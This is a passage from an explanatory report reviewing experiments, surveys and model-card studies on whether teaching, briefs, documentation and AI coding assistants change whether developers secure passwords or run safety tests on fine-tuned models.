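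AI coding assistants complicate this comparison in a way that didn't affect the 2020 study. If a student asks one to write the training script, the code may reflect the assistant's defaults more than the instructor's. As another baseline, researchers could give the same project brief to several assistants and check how often they include a safety test unprompted.

The study would also need about 200 projects per group to distinguish reliably between a group in which 10% of students run a safety test and one in which 20% do. Almansoori and colleagues found 253 students across 16 universities, in a course that almost every computer science department teaches.

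## Experiments on whether instruction changes what developers build

Experiments can separate the effect of teaching from the effect of the assignment, because researchers give everyone the same task and choose what to tell each person. Comparing students' code with their instructors' code can't do this. In the best-known series of experiments, security researchers asked developers to build password storage, told only some of them to make it secure, and examined what both groups built.

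### Storing passwords, with and without a request

A website that keeps passwords as plain text exposes all of them if someone steals the database. It is safer to store a hash, the output of a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes the password they enter and compares the result with the stored hash. A good scheme also adds a salt, random text that differs for each user, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. It then repeats the calculation many times, which hardly delays a login but slows an attacker. Someone who can compute a billion hashes a second can try only about 100,000 passwords a second if each guess takes 10,000 repetitions.

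In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) gave 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to eight hours to write the registration code for a social network. They asked ten of the students to store the passwords securely and told the other ten that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks. Half of each group used Spring, which has a ready-made tool for hashing passwords, and the rest used JavaServer Faces (JSF), which does not.

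None of the ten students in the unasked group hashed the passwords, although six of them could explain hashing in some depth in later interviews. One student in the other group could explain neither hashing nor salting but found Spring's tool and scored 6 out of 7 for security, the highest score anyone reached. In a pilot, some students in the unasked group went back and added secure storage after reaching the survey questions about password security, so they had the skill but hadn't realised that the task called for it.

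*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) then extended the experiment to 40 students. The table shows the results beside those of a later study of freelancers. In the table, a solution counts as secure if it used any hash function, even a weak one.

| Participants | Secure when asked | Secure when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
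| Freelancers, first submission | 13 of 21 | 4 of 21 |

It is striking that none of the 20 students hashed passwords unasked, but 20 is a small sample. If 10% of all students would do so, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 12% of the time.

Of the 20 students in the unasked group, eight said they hadn't known that hashing and salting were important, two believed their passwords were secure although they had done nothing to protect them, and two had tried to protect them and failed. The other eight seem to have known they should protect the passwords, but three put working code first, two said security wasn't part of the task, and three gave no reason. Some may have claimed knowledge to avoid embarrassment. Taken at face value, the answers suggest that a lesson on hashing would have taught about half the group something new, while the rest needed a reason to use what they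 knew.

The students in the study had taken between zero and four security courses. Naiakshina and colleagues found no significant link between these courses and secure storage, but this is little evidence that the courses failed. The estimate was so imprecise that the courses could have cut the odds of a secure solution by about 70% or multiplied them by seven.

### Would paid developers behave differently?

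Fifteen of the 28 students whose solutions were insecure said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real employer. To check this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues posed as a start-up that had just lost its developer (*If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, 2019). They hired 43 freelancers for 100 or 200 euros each to finish the registration code for a site where people share sports photos. They excluded one freelancer who suspected a study from the statistics.

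Among participants who weren't asked for security, the freelancers did somewhat better than the students, but 17 of the 21 freelancers still submitted insecure code. Higher pay may have helped. Counting freelancers who were asked for security and those who weren't, 11 of the 22 paid 200 euros submitted a secure first solution, compared with six of the 20 paid 100 euros, but the difference could easily be due to chance in a sample this small.

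The request led more freelancers to try to protect the passwords but had less effect on how well they did it. Of the 13 who hashed the passwords after being asked, five used MD5, a fast and outdated function, without a salt. One freelancer called secure storage "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes. Others used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse. If only a score of 6 counts as secure, the gap between the groups shrinks to five of 21 with the request against two of 21 without it.

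The request may also have changed who took the job. At 100 euros, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted when the offer mentioned security, compared with 12 of 18 when it didn't. If freelancers who felt unsure about security were the most likely to decline, the group asked for security would look more capable than a random set of freelancers, and selection would account for part of the request's apparent effect.

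Naiakshina's dissertation, *Don't Blame Developers!* (2020), added 36 developers employed by companies. They produced secure solutions significantly more often than the students had, though the request still made a significant difference. Their advantage may come from work rather than education. *Engaging Company Developers in Security Research Studies* (Serafini, Horstmann and Naiakshina, 2024) describes the corporate environment as a significant influence on security behaviour.

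This finding applies fairly directly to the retailer's chatbot. Adding "check that it still refuses dangerous requests" to the brief might have had more effect than a lecture on red-teaming two years earlier. But the password request had a well-known answer that people could paste, and every student who produced a secure solution had pasted code. Someone asked to make a chatbot safe will find less agreement on what to paste, and could settle for a check as inadequate as unsalted MD5 is for passwords, such as typing in three rude questions and reading the replies.

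Employers can't rely on requests for everything, either. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021) notes that developers may develop security fatigue if they are constantly prompted. A brief that lists 30 safety checks may get less attention than one that lists two.

### The same tasks with different documentation

The searches for Stack Overflow code in finished apps did not show who had copied from whom. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) dealt with this problem in *You Get Where You're Looking for* by controlling what developers could read. They gave 54 people four Android programming tasks and assigned each person to one of four conditions: Stack Overflow only, Android's official documentation only, two books, or a free choice of sources. Most were students, and eight worked as Android programmers.

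Each task had at least one secure and one insecure solution that worked. In one, participants had to make a button dial a customer support number. The secure solution opens the phone's dialler with the number filled in. The insecure one places the call directly, so the app has to request a permission that the secure solution doesn't need. The researchers checked beforehand that every source contained a secure answer to every task. They didn't mention security in the instructions, though two of the tasks, on encrypted connections and stored logins, hinted at it.

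Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) later published these counts in a magazine article on the experiment:

| Source | Working solutions | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 | 17 |
| Two books | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 | 10 |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 | 3 |

Participants using Stack Overflow completed 67% of their tasks, while those using the official documentation completed 40%. But only 51% of the working Stack Overflow solutions were secure, compared with 86% for the official documentation. The percentages imply that both groups had the same number of tasks, so their counts can be compared directly. Each group produced 18 working solutions that were secure, but the Stack Overflow group produced 14 more working solutions that were insecure.

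The best explanation is probably that a forum answer deals with the problem in the question. For example, if a programmer asks how to get rid of a certificate error, code that accepts every certificate will do that. The official documentation is more careful but harder to turn into working code within the 20 to 30 minutes allowed for each task. Participants who could use any source often read the documentation first, then pasted something from Stack Overflow as time ran out.

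The 86% probably overstates the documentation's benefit. Acar and colleagues scored security only for working solutions, and anyone who finished with the documentation, which was harder to use, may have been a better programmer to begin with. The books avoid the apparent trade-off between working code and secure code, since they led to the most working solutions and the most secure ones. However, one of them was *Android Security Internals*, so this group had a security textbook to consult.

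Participants mentioned security aloud while working on 21% of tasks, but when the researchers asked afterwards, they reported having considered it in 60%. The 14 participants who were working or had recently worked as programmers finished slightly more tasks than the others, and their solutions were about as secure as the others'.

Researchers could run the same experiment on fine-tuning in an afternoon. They might give every engineer the same model and data, give half of them Hugging Face's DPO exercise and the other half a version that ends with a refusal test, and count how many in each group test their finished model for refusals. TRL's DPO guide would suit this design less well because it has no safety test for a hurried engineer to find.

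### Trials inside courses

Course trials last longer than a laboratory session and show what students do when other work competes for their time. *XSS for the Masses* (Shar, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-hour security lecture added to a compulsory web programming course at Singapore Management University. The lecture showed students how to find weaknesses with ZAP, a free scanner that attacks a running website and reports which attacks succeed. Groups could then earn up to two bonus marks out of 25 on their project for secure coding or a good scanner report.

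The researchers ran ZAP on 87 projects from the two previous years and 92 from the year of the lecture. The median number of vulnerabilities per project fell about 8%, from 56 to 51.5. The mean rose from 73 to 94 only because one project had 2,569 vulnerabilities; without that project, the mean was 67.

This is a small improvement, and the lecture may not have caused all of it, since the study compared different classes in different years. Students could also run ZAP, the scanner that the researchers later used to evaluate their sites. A group could improve its result by fixing its site until ZAP reported no more problems, even if it hadn't learned to write safer code in future projects. High-risk problems made up about 0.5% of the total in both periods, so students seem to have fixed mainly the easier ones.

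Groups declared a serious effort on security in only 15 of the 92 projects. Those projects had a median of 34 vulnerabilities, well below the rest, but their groups had volunteered and some had members with security experience. Many other groups spent their time on bonuses for visual features, which felt closer to the course. In the survey afterwards, 39% of respondents cited lack of time as a major reason for leaving security out. One student with a security background wanted to include it, but the rest of the group voted against it as too risky.

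The lecture also came late, in week 8, when many groups had already planned their projects. Some added security around week 10 and found that their changes broke other people's code. Students suggested that lecturers point out good and bad practice during ordinary lessons instead. Shar and colleagues concluded that they should introduce security earlier and perhaps make it part of the main marking scheme. Ohio State's default project already treats safety this way, while Stanford's CS336 leaves it in an optional supplement.

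Judged by student opinion, the Singapore course would have looked much better. In the same survey, which about a third of students answered, 71% thought web security should probably or definitely be part of such courses, and 89% wanted to learn more about it.

Other teams have built secure coding lessons into the editor students use. ASIDE, a plug-in for the Eclipse code editor, flags insecure Java as the student types, explains the problem and can generate part of the fix. Shar and colleagues describe a trial with 20 students in which it raised their awareness. ASIDE's successor, ESIDE, helped students in an advanced web course understand why their code was insecure. But students with deadlines can ignore warnings that don't affect their marks, and ESIDE's developers found that it needed careful incentives to be effective.

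A secure programming clinic offers the same kind of feedback from a person. Matt Bishop and B. J. Orvis proposed one in 2006, modelled on the writing centres where students get help with essays. Students bring their code, and someone who knows about security goes through it with them. A clinic can deal with a misunderstanding that a plug-in would miss, such as that of the student who set a copying limit to the length of the input. But it takes far more staff time and, unless attendance is compulsory, reaches only the students who turn up.

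Towson University in Maryland took a broader approach, with short security exercises and checklists for three successive introductory courses. Repetition could plausibly build a habit, since students meet the same checks repeatedly, before they settle into a way of working. The evaluation included coding tasks as well as tests before and after the teaching, which makes it more thorough than most.

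*A Systematic Mapping Study on Teaching of Security Concepts in Programming Courses* recorded how each of 24 papers evaluated its work. Seventeen used an opinion survey after the teaching. Seven analysed students' code, five to find out whether a teaching method had worked and two to look for gaps in knowledge. The researchers recommended tests, coding tasks and code analysis for all future studies, because an opinion survey can't measure skill.

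A machine learning lecturer could easily copy the Singapore design by offering marks for a safety evaluation and comparing projects with the previous year's. The lecturer would need to mark the projects with a different test from the one given to students, so that they couldn't train their models to pass the marking test.

### Does ethics teaching change decisions?

Ethics teaching is harder to test because its outcomes are rarely as clear as whether a developer hashed a password. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short ethical scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They explicitly told some participants to consider the ACM code of ethics. They observed no difference between these participants' answers and those of a control group.

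The instruction in the password studies made a large difference, and the code of ethics may have had less effect because it was less specific. "Store the passwords securely" names a task that the developer can complete and the client can check, whereas a code of ethics sets out general duties and leaves developers to work out what follows in each case. Participants may also have known the obvious duties already. The comparison is only suggestive, since the password studies measured code and the ethics studies measured answers about imagined situations, but it favours specific instructions. A course that tells students to "consider the risks" of a fine-tuned model will probably have less effect than one that tells them to run 50 harmful requests before and after training.

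Evaluations of ethics modules in computing courses have more often measured students' attitudes than what they build. *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (Horton et al., 2022) reported that modules at the University of Toronto had positive effects on students' interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with ethical questions. Both are worthwhile aims for a short module, and interested students may take a longer course later.

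Interest and confidence are poor evidence of what people do, though. In the freelancer study, 14 of the 30 people who said they stored passwords securely even without instructions had first submitted an insecure solution. Among the students, nine of the 14 in the asked group who believed their storage was secure said they would have done the same unasked, but only two of the 20 students in the unasked group had tried to make theirs secure.

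### Testing skill and habit separately

No published experiment appears to have taught AI safety, red-teaming or model evaluation to a randomly chosen group and then recorded whether its members tested a model without being asked. The password studies suggest how to design one. Researchers could randomly assign people to a lesson on safety evaluation or on something else, then have everyone fine-tune the retailer's chatbot. Half of each group would get a brief that asks for a safety check, and half would get one that doesn't. The invented figures below show the share of each group that runs a competent safety test.

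| | Brief asks for a safety check | Brief doesn't mention safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lesson | 60% | 10% |
| Other lesson | 30% | 8% |

In this example, the lesson doubles the share of people who can do the job on request but raises the share who do it unprompted by only two percentage points. A normal exam would produce results like those in the left-hand column, because an exam question is itself a request, and the lecturer would reasonably conclude that the teaching had worked. To reliably distinguish the 8% and 10% in the right-hand column, researchers would need roughly 3,200 people in each group, more than almost any course could supply, though they could detect a large change with far fewer.

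AI coding assistants would complicate this experiment, as they would a comparison of students' code. The password and Android studies date from 2020 or earlier, when developers pasted code from websites. Today, an assistant asked to write a registration page would probably hash the passwords without being told to.

The experiments also don't show whether the effects last. The Android tasks took minutes, the password tasks hours or days, and the Singapore projects part of a term. Most of the Bonn students said afterwards that they had learned a lot from the deception and would think about security in future jobs, even if nobody asked them to. It would be useful to know whether they did, since discovering that you stored passwords in plain text may be more memorable than a lecture.

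Researchers can follow up with participants through a code review instead of another full day of programming. *Lessons Learned in Five Years of Conducting Security Studies With Software Developers* (Naiakshina, Danilova and Smith, 2022) describes a study in which 44 freelancers reviewed insecure password code. The review took less time than the programming version and gave similar results on security awareness and the effect of asking for security. A university could send its machine learning graduates a fine-tuning script with no safety test two years after the course, ask for a general review, and count how many notice the omission. The count would probably overstate how many of them run a safety test at work, because spotting an omission in someone else's script may be easier than remembering the test in one's own.

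## What practitioners use, and where they learned it

Nobody appears to have followed machine learning graduates into their jobs to find out whether they run safety tests. The best substitutes are surveys and interviews of AI developers and the descriptions they publish with their models. Researchers have learned a fair amount from these sources about what developers do, but much less about where developers learned to do it.

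### What developers report doing

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied people who, roughly like the retailer's graduate, build software on models that somebody else trained. They analysed interviews with 16 developers and then surveyed 86 more people. Respondents rated how often they took various precautions against problems with data, bad model behaviour and misuse, from 1 ("I don't do this at all") to 4 ("I prioritise this as a critical task").

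Most respondents said they tested their models. Testing for bad behaviour, such as biased or harmful answers, averaged 3.22, and testing for misuse, such as jailbreaks, averaged 2.94. Testing for bad behaviour was a low priority for 16% of respondents, compared with 27% for misuse. The most common precaution was improving the quality of the data, and the least common was collecting users' feedback, which about 13% never did.

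The survey can't show how good these tests were, because people who tested in different ways could all truthfully say they tested regularly. For example, one interviewee picked some questions at random and checked that the answers were safe, while another used a language model to judge answers for invented facts, bias and harm.

Gao and colleagues sort the technical safeguards into better data, repeated model refinement, input and output filters, and ordinary security practices. The preference-training methods RLHF and DPO have no category of their own. One interviewee rewrote the prompt to keep a chatbot polite, and another screened output with Llama Guard, a model that detects unsafe text. Neither fix needs a training run. A course that spends two weeks on preference training and ten minutes on filters may be prioritizing the wrong topic for developers like these.

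Some developers relied on the company that made the model to handle safety. One said many people choose Meta's models and added, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". This default is risky for anyone who fine-tunes the model, because even harmless training data can weaken its refusals.

These answers probably make practice look better than it is. The researchers contacted 667 Hugging Face users and interviewed 13 of them; the other interviewees came from the researchers' own contacts. People who spend an hour discussing AI safety are likely to care about it more than most, and most people are reluctant to tell a researcher that they skip safety tests.

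### What has changed since 2019

Fairness has the longest research record. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Studies including one of the earliest, by Kenneth Holstein and colleagues in 2019, found that teams reacted to outside reports of bias instead of looking for it themselves. Many participants in the early studies had never tested a model for fairness. In another 2019 study, employers told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities".

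Studies since 2023 describe in-house procedures, specialist staff and regular use of fairness software more often than earlier studies did. A larger share of respondents considered fairness important in a 2024 survey than in Holstein's study, but the two samples differed. Another researcher avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and the interviewees also thought AI ethics had become more important. However, interviews about importance don't show how many people ran a test.

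Developers also worry about attacks on their systems. When Gao and colleagues asked about "AI safety" in general, one interviewee immediately named jailbreaks and data theft. In the survey, 87% of respondents rated malicious use as a very or extremely important concern. But developers tested for misuse less often than for bad behaviour.

Much of the recent growth isn't default use. When a company makes fairness testing part of its release process, engineers run the test because they have to, and some now have documentation targets in their performance reviews. The closest thing to a default in Deng and colleagues' review is a study in which fairness testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where employers supported learning and the use of fairness toolkits. This suggests that a required practice can become a habit, but those developers still worked for the employers who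 had encouraged it.

### Training, employers and other explanations

Practitioners give many reasons for doing too little, and surveys are a poor way to rank them. The table shows how many of Gao and colleagues' respondents agreed that each obstacle was a problem.

| Obstacle | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Models are hard to interpret | 87% |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 86% |
| Missing benchmarks and metrics | 85% |
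| Too few people | 83% |
| Unclear policies | 79% |
| Too little time and money | 74% |

The counts for gaps in knowledge and a shortage of people differ by only two or three respondents. Respondents didn't have to choose between obstacles, so most agreed with nearly all of them.

Deng and colleagues' review has the same problem on a larger scale. Of its 161 papers, more than 120 reported that practitioners lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 reported that companies gave this work a low priority, so at least 80 must have reported both. An engineer who lacks both training and time can't easily tell which prevented a test.

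The interviews are more helpful because they describe particular cases. Employers seem to have the most direct influence on whether practitioners take precautions at all. In Gao and colleagues' study, a large company's policy required a developer to encrypt data before transferring it, while a developer in a small team relied on a verbal agreement that nobody would take devices with sensitive data out of the office. Deng and colleagues also found that start-ups struggled more than large companies to make room for this work. A retailer with one machine learning graduate is probably more like a start-up in this respect.

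Customers and the law can both change an employer's priorities. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers asked for it. Practitioners also often mention regulation when they ask managers for money. But in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, organisations often formally required fairness testing without providing the expertise to do it, so the testing remained improvised. People who had to fit their checks into a product team's schedule said they had time only for superficial ones.

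Tools make it easier to begin, but many don't suit the job. Standard fairness toolkits were designed for systems that classify things, such as loan applications, and practitioners who build chatbots have found them little help with toxic or invented answers. Tools can also give false reassurance. In one study, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that the model was fair.

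That last case is probably this literature's best argument for teaching. Employers, customers and laws can lead a team to schedule a test, but someone still has to know which test to run and what a good result would prove. Similarly, more of the freelancers tried to store passwords securely when asked to, but many of those who tried used a weak method.

### Who asked about education?

Very few studies investigate where people learned their methods. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) comes closest to linking education with technique. In its interviews, people who red-team language models understood the task in two main ways, shaped by their disciplinary training and research background. One participant described red-teaming as a hard exploration problem, a view that goes with measuring how many attacks succeed and how varied they are. The interviews are direct testimony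 about education, though people also choose disciplines that suit how they already think.

Other interviewees learned at work. Deng and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which people picked up responsible AI skills from mentors, colleagues and professional communities. Practitioners in the United States and Britain often first noticed the subject through company policies or public debate. Europeans frequently mentioned the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, and Australians their government's AI ethics principles. University courses are not among these first encounters, but they may still have mattered, because someone who first noticed fairness through a company policy could have learned the relevant statistics in a course years earlier.

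For most of the other evidence, we have to guess what part education played. Gao and colleagues asked about background, concerns, practices and challenges, and recorded interviewees' degrees, but the 86% who agreed that knowledge gaps were a problem could have had poor courses, no courses or good courses that were out of date. Many papers in Deng and colleagues' review recommend adding responsible AI to university curricula. These recommendations may be sensible, but they are based mostly on what practitioners lack rather than on comparisons of people who were taught differently. Only two of the 161 papers reported controlled experiments.

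### What public models reveal

Anyone can read the model cards on Hugging Face, where developers can describe a model's purpose, training and limits. Studying these cards avoids relying on people's memories, but the results depend heavily on what researchers count.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected data on 1.86 million models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to extract information about 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched the cards of the 500 most downloaded models for safety-related keywords.

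| Study | What the researchers counted | Share of models |
|---|---|---|
| Laufer and colleagues | Any model card | 67% |
| Erfan and colleagues | Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Erfan and colleagues | A safety-risk assessment | 9.8% |
| Chae and colleagues | Safety-related content | 75.2% |

The 75.2% figure overstates how common safety testing is. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often contained only a general disclaimer, such as a warning that the model may produce harmful content, and described no tests. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), which drew on 2,672 cards with distinct risk descriptions, gives "makes mistakes" as an example of a vague one.

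The 9.8% figure is probably too low. Erfan and colleagues' tool recorded evaluation metrics for none of the 97,940 models, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found them in more than 90% of a sample of 100 cards. The samples differ, but not by enough to explain a result of zero. Erfan and colleagues warn that the tool's limitations may affect which fields appear. In the smaller sample, cards often mentioned safety evaluation but rarely described it in depth, which may be the fairest summary of all these counts.

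Chae and colleagues found that the amount of safety documentation depended much more on who made a model than on how popular it was. Meta's and Google's model cards contained more safety keywords than those for Alibaba's Qwen models. This would fit with company policies and templates determining what developers write. Laufer and colleagues found that cards tend to become shorter and more standardised as people fine-tune one another's models. The original company's safety information could therefore disappear from the card just as further training makes that information less reliable.

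Someone planning to fine-tune a model would also like to know how well its safeguards survive further training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reviewed the documentation of several developers' open models and found tests of deliberate tampering for only one, OpenAI's gpt-oss.

No study appears to have measured how common preference training is. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) estimated that models made by supervised fine-tuning received 21% of Hugging Face downloads, and models given further pre-training 16%, but it has no separate figure for RLHF or DPO. Researchers could get a partial count from the model cards that the TRL library writes automatically, which name the training method. The count would miss models from anyone who used another library or rewrote the card, and it would include many models made for course assignments.

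### Why a missing report doesn't prove a missing test

A developer may test a model for safety without reporting it. A company might keep the results private because they reveal a weakness, or because the model was meant for internal use. A training script may upload the model card as soon as training ends, before anyone can test the model. If one in three developers who ran a safety test reported it, a reporting rate of 10% would mean that 30% had tested.

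Public models are also a poor sample of the models in actual use. Many are experiments, like the copies of the DPO exercise described earlier, while the retailer's chatbot would probably never appear on Hugging Face. A better study would randomly sample developers whose model cards don't mention testing, ask whether they had tested the model, and request the results from those who said yes. Until then, the cards are better evidence of what the next user can find out than of what the developer did, which still matters because a retailer choosing a model can't benefit from a test that nobody reported.

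### Coding assistants as a source of defaults

An engineer who asks a coding assistant to "fine-tune this model on our support chats" may never open a tutorial. The assistant picks the library, the training method and the final test, unless the engineer specifies them. Researchers have begun to measure these choices, though mostly for ordinary software.

In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight language models 525 Python tasks without naming a library and collected three answers to each. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all the tasks. In up to 45% of cases, the models used NumPy, a popular library for numerical work, where the reference solution did not. The prompts required an outside library, which could have encouraged this, but the models showed similar preferences when the researchers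 changed that instruction.

The researchers also asked the models for initial code for five projects that needed high performance, such as a low-latency trading platform. The models used Python in 58% of cases, although it is a poor fit for these projects, and never used Rust, a faster language with strong protection against memory errors. When asked to rank the best technologies for a project, the models often gave a different order from the one implied by their code, much like the students who could explain password hashing but didn't use it. Asking an assistant whether safety tests are important therefore wouldn't reveal whether it includes them.

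The eight models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, studied Anthropic's more recent coding agent, which can install software and edit a whole project. They gave it 2,430 open-ended requests in real code repositories, using three models and four types of project, and never named a tool. They could identify a choice in 85.3% of cases. The agent's most common choice was to write custom code instead of using an existing product, which it did in 12 of the 20 categories.

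Their company, Amplifying, later repeated the exercise with a newer model, Claude Fable. *What Fable Actually Chooses* (Amplifying, 2026) reports that custom code accounted for 21.4% of the choices, up from 11% two model generations earlier. Fable chose Stripe every time it named a payment tool. In 13 of the 20 categories, the most common choice changed with the project's surrounding software. Amplifying sells advice to software companies that want coding agents to use their products, so it has an interest in showing that these choices matter. The counts are still useful because anyone can repeat the requests.

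If this pattern carried over to fine-tuning, one model's default could end up in thousands of projects, including those of engineers who had taken very different courses. The trend towards custom code would also matter, because an assistant that writes its own training loop would bypass any safety check that a library's maintainers had added.

### How secure is the code?

Researchers have worried about the security of AI-written code since the first popular assistants. In an early study of GitHub Copilot, about 40% of completions were vulnerable in situations chosen for their security risks, according to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026). Later work summarised in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) found that 45% of samples from a range of models failed security tests, and that newer and larger models did no better. A separate analysis found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 GitHub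 files attributed to AI tools.

These rates don't show a decline from 40% to 12%, because researchers chose the tasks in the first study to provoke mistakes, while the GitHub files include plenty of code with no security role. They also don't describe the models of late 2026, which are much better at programming. A fair comparison would give the same tasks to old models, new models and human developers.

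People also have to notice when the code is wrong. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure. Another user study partly conflicts with this result, so assistants don't necessarily make people careless. But overconfidence would be particularly harmful in fine-tuning, where a script looks finished if it runs without errors and raises a benchmark score.

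No published study seems to have measured how often coding assistants add a safety evaluation to a fine-tuning script without being asked. Such a study could follow the design of Amplifying's security research from April 2026, which used six development tasks that left the security settings unspecified, then ran 33 exploit tests on the resulting code. Researchers could ask assistants to build the retailer's chatbot and then run their own safety tests on the results, since an assistant might write a test that misses the main problems.

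### Does human teaching matter less?

AI assistants probably reduce the influence of courses in one respect. If an assistant writes the training script, it matters less which script the engineer practised on as a student. Four homework assignments on DPO will have little effect on the choice of method if the engineer accepts whatever the assistant proposes.

The engineer still decides what to ask for and whether to accept the result. In the password experiments, a short request for security had a large effect on what people built, and a similar request to an assistant takes a few seconds. Engineers who have seen a fine-tuned model lose its refusals have a reason to make that request, while others may not notice that otherwise good code lacks a refusal test. On this view, courses should spend less time on writing training loops and more on specifying and judging tests. The argument is weaker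 if assistants become good enough to raise the issue themselves, because engineers' education would then matter mainly when they were tempted to skip the test.

Teaching could also influence the assistants, because language models learn from public text and code, including lecture notes, tutorials and students' repositories. A tutorial that ends with a chat benchmark may therefore affect scripts the assistants write for people who never read it. Twist and colleagues suggest that the models' preferences could come from how often libraries appear in public code, from the mix of languages in the training data, or from post-training, but they didn't separate these causes. The rise in custom code between generations of Claude is equally hard to explain, since Anthropic may have changed both the data and the post-training. If post-training has the larger effect, a few AI companies have more influence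 over these defaults than everyone who writes tutorials.

Written material can have a more immediate effect when an agent reads documentation while it works. Amplifying offers software companies a way to test this by changing the documentation, rerunning the same task and comparing the results. Researchers could use agents instead of engineers in the experiment proposed earlier, on adding a refusal test to a DPO tutorial, and run hundreds of trials in a day. The results would apply only to agents, but agents may soon be most of the tutorial's readers.
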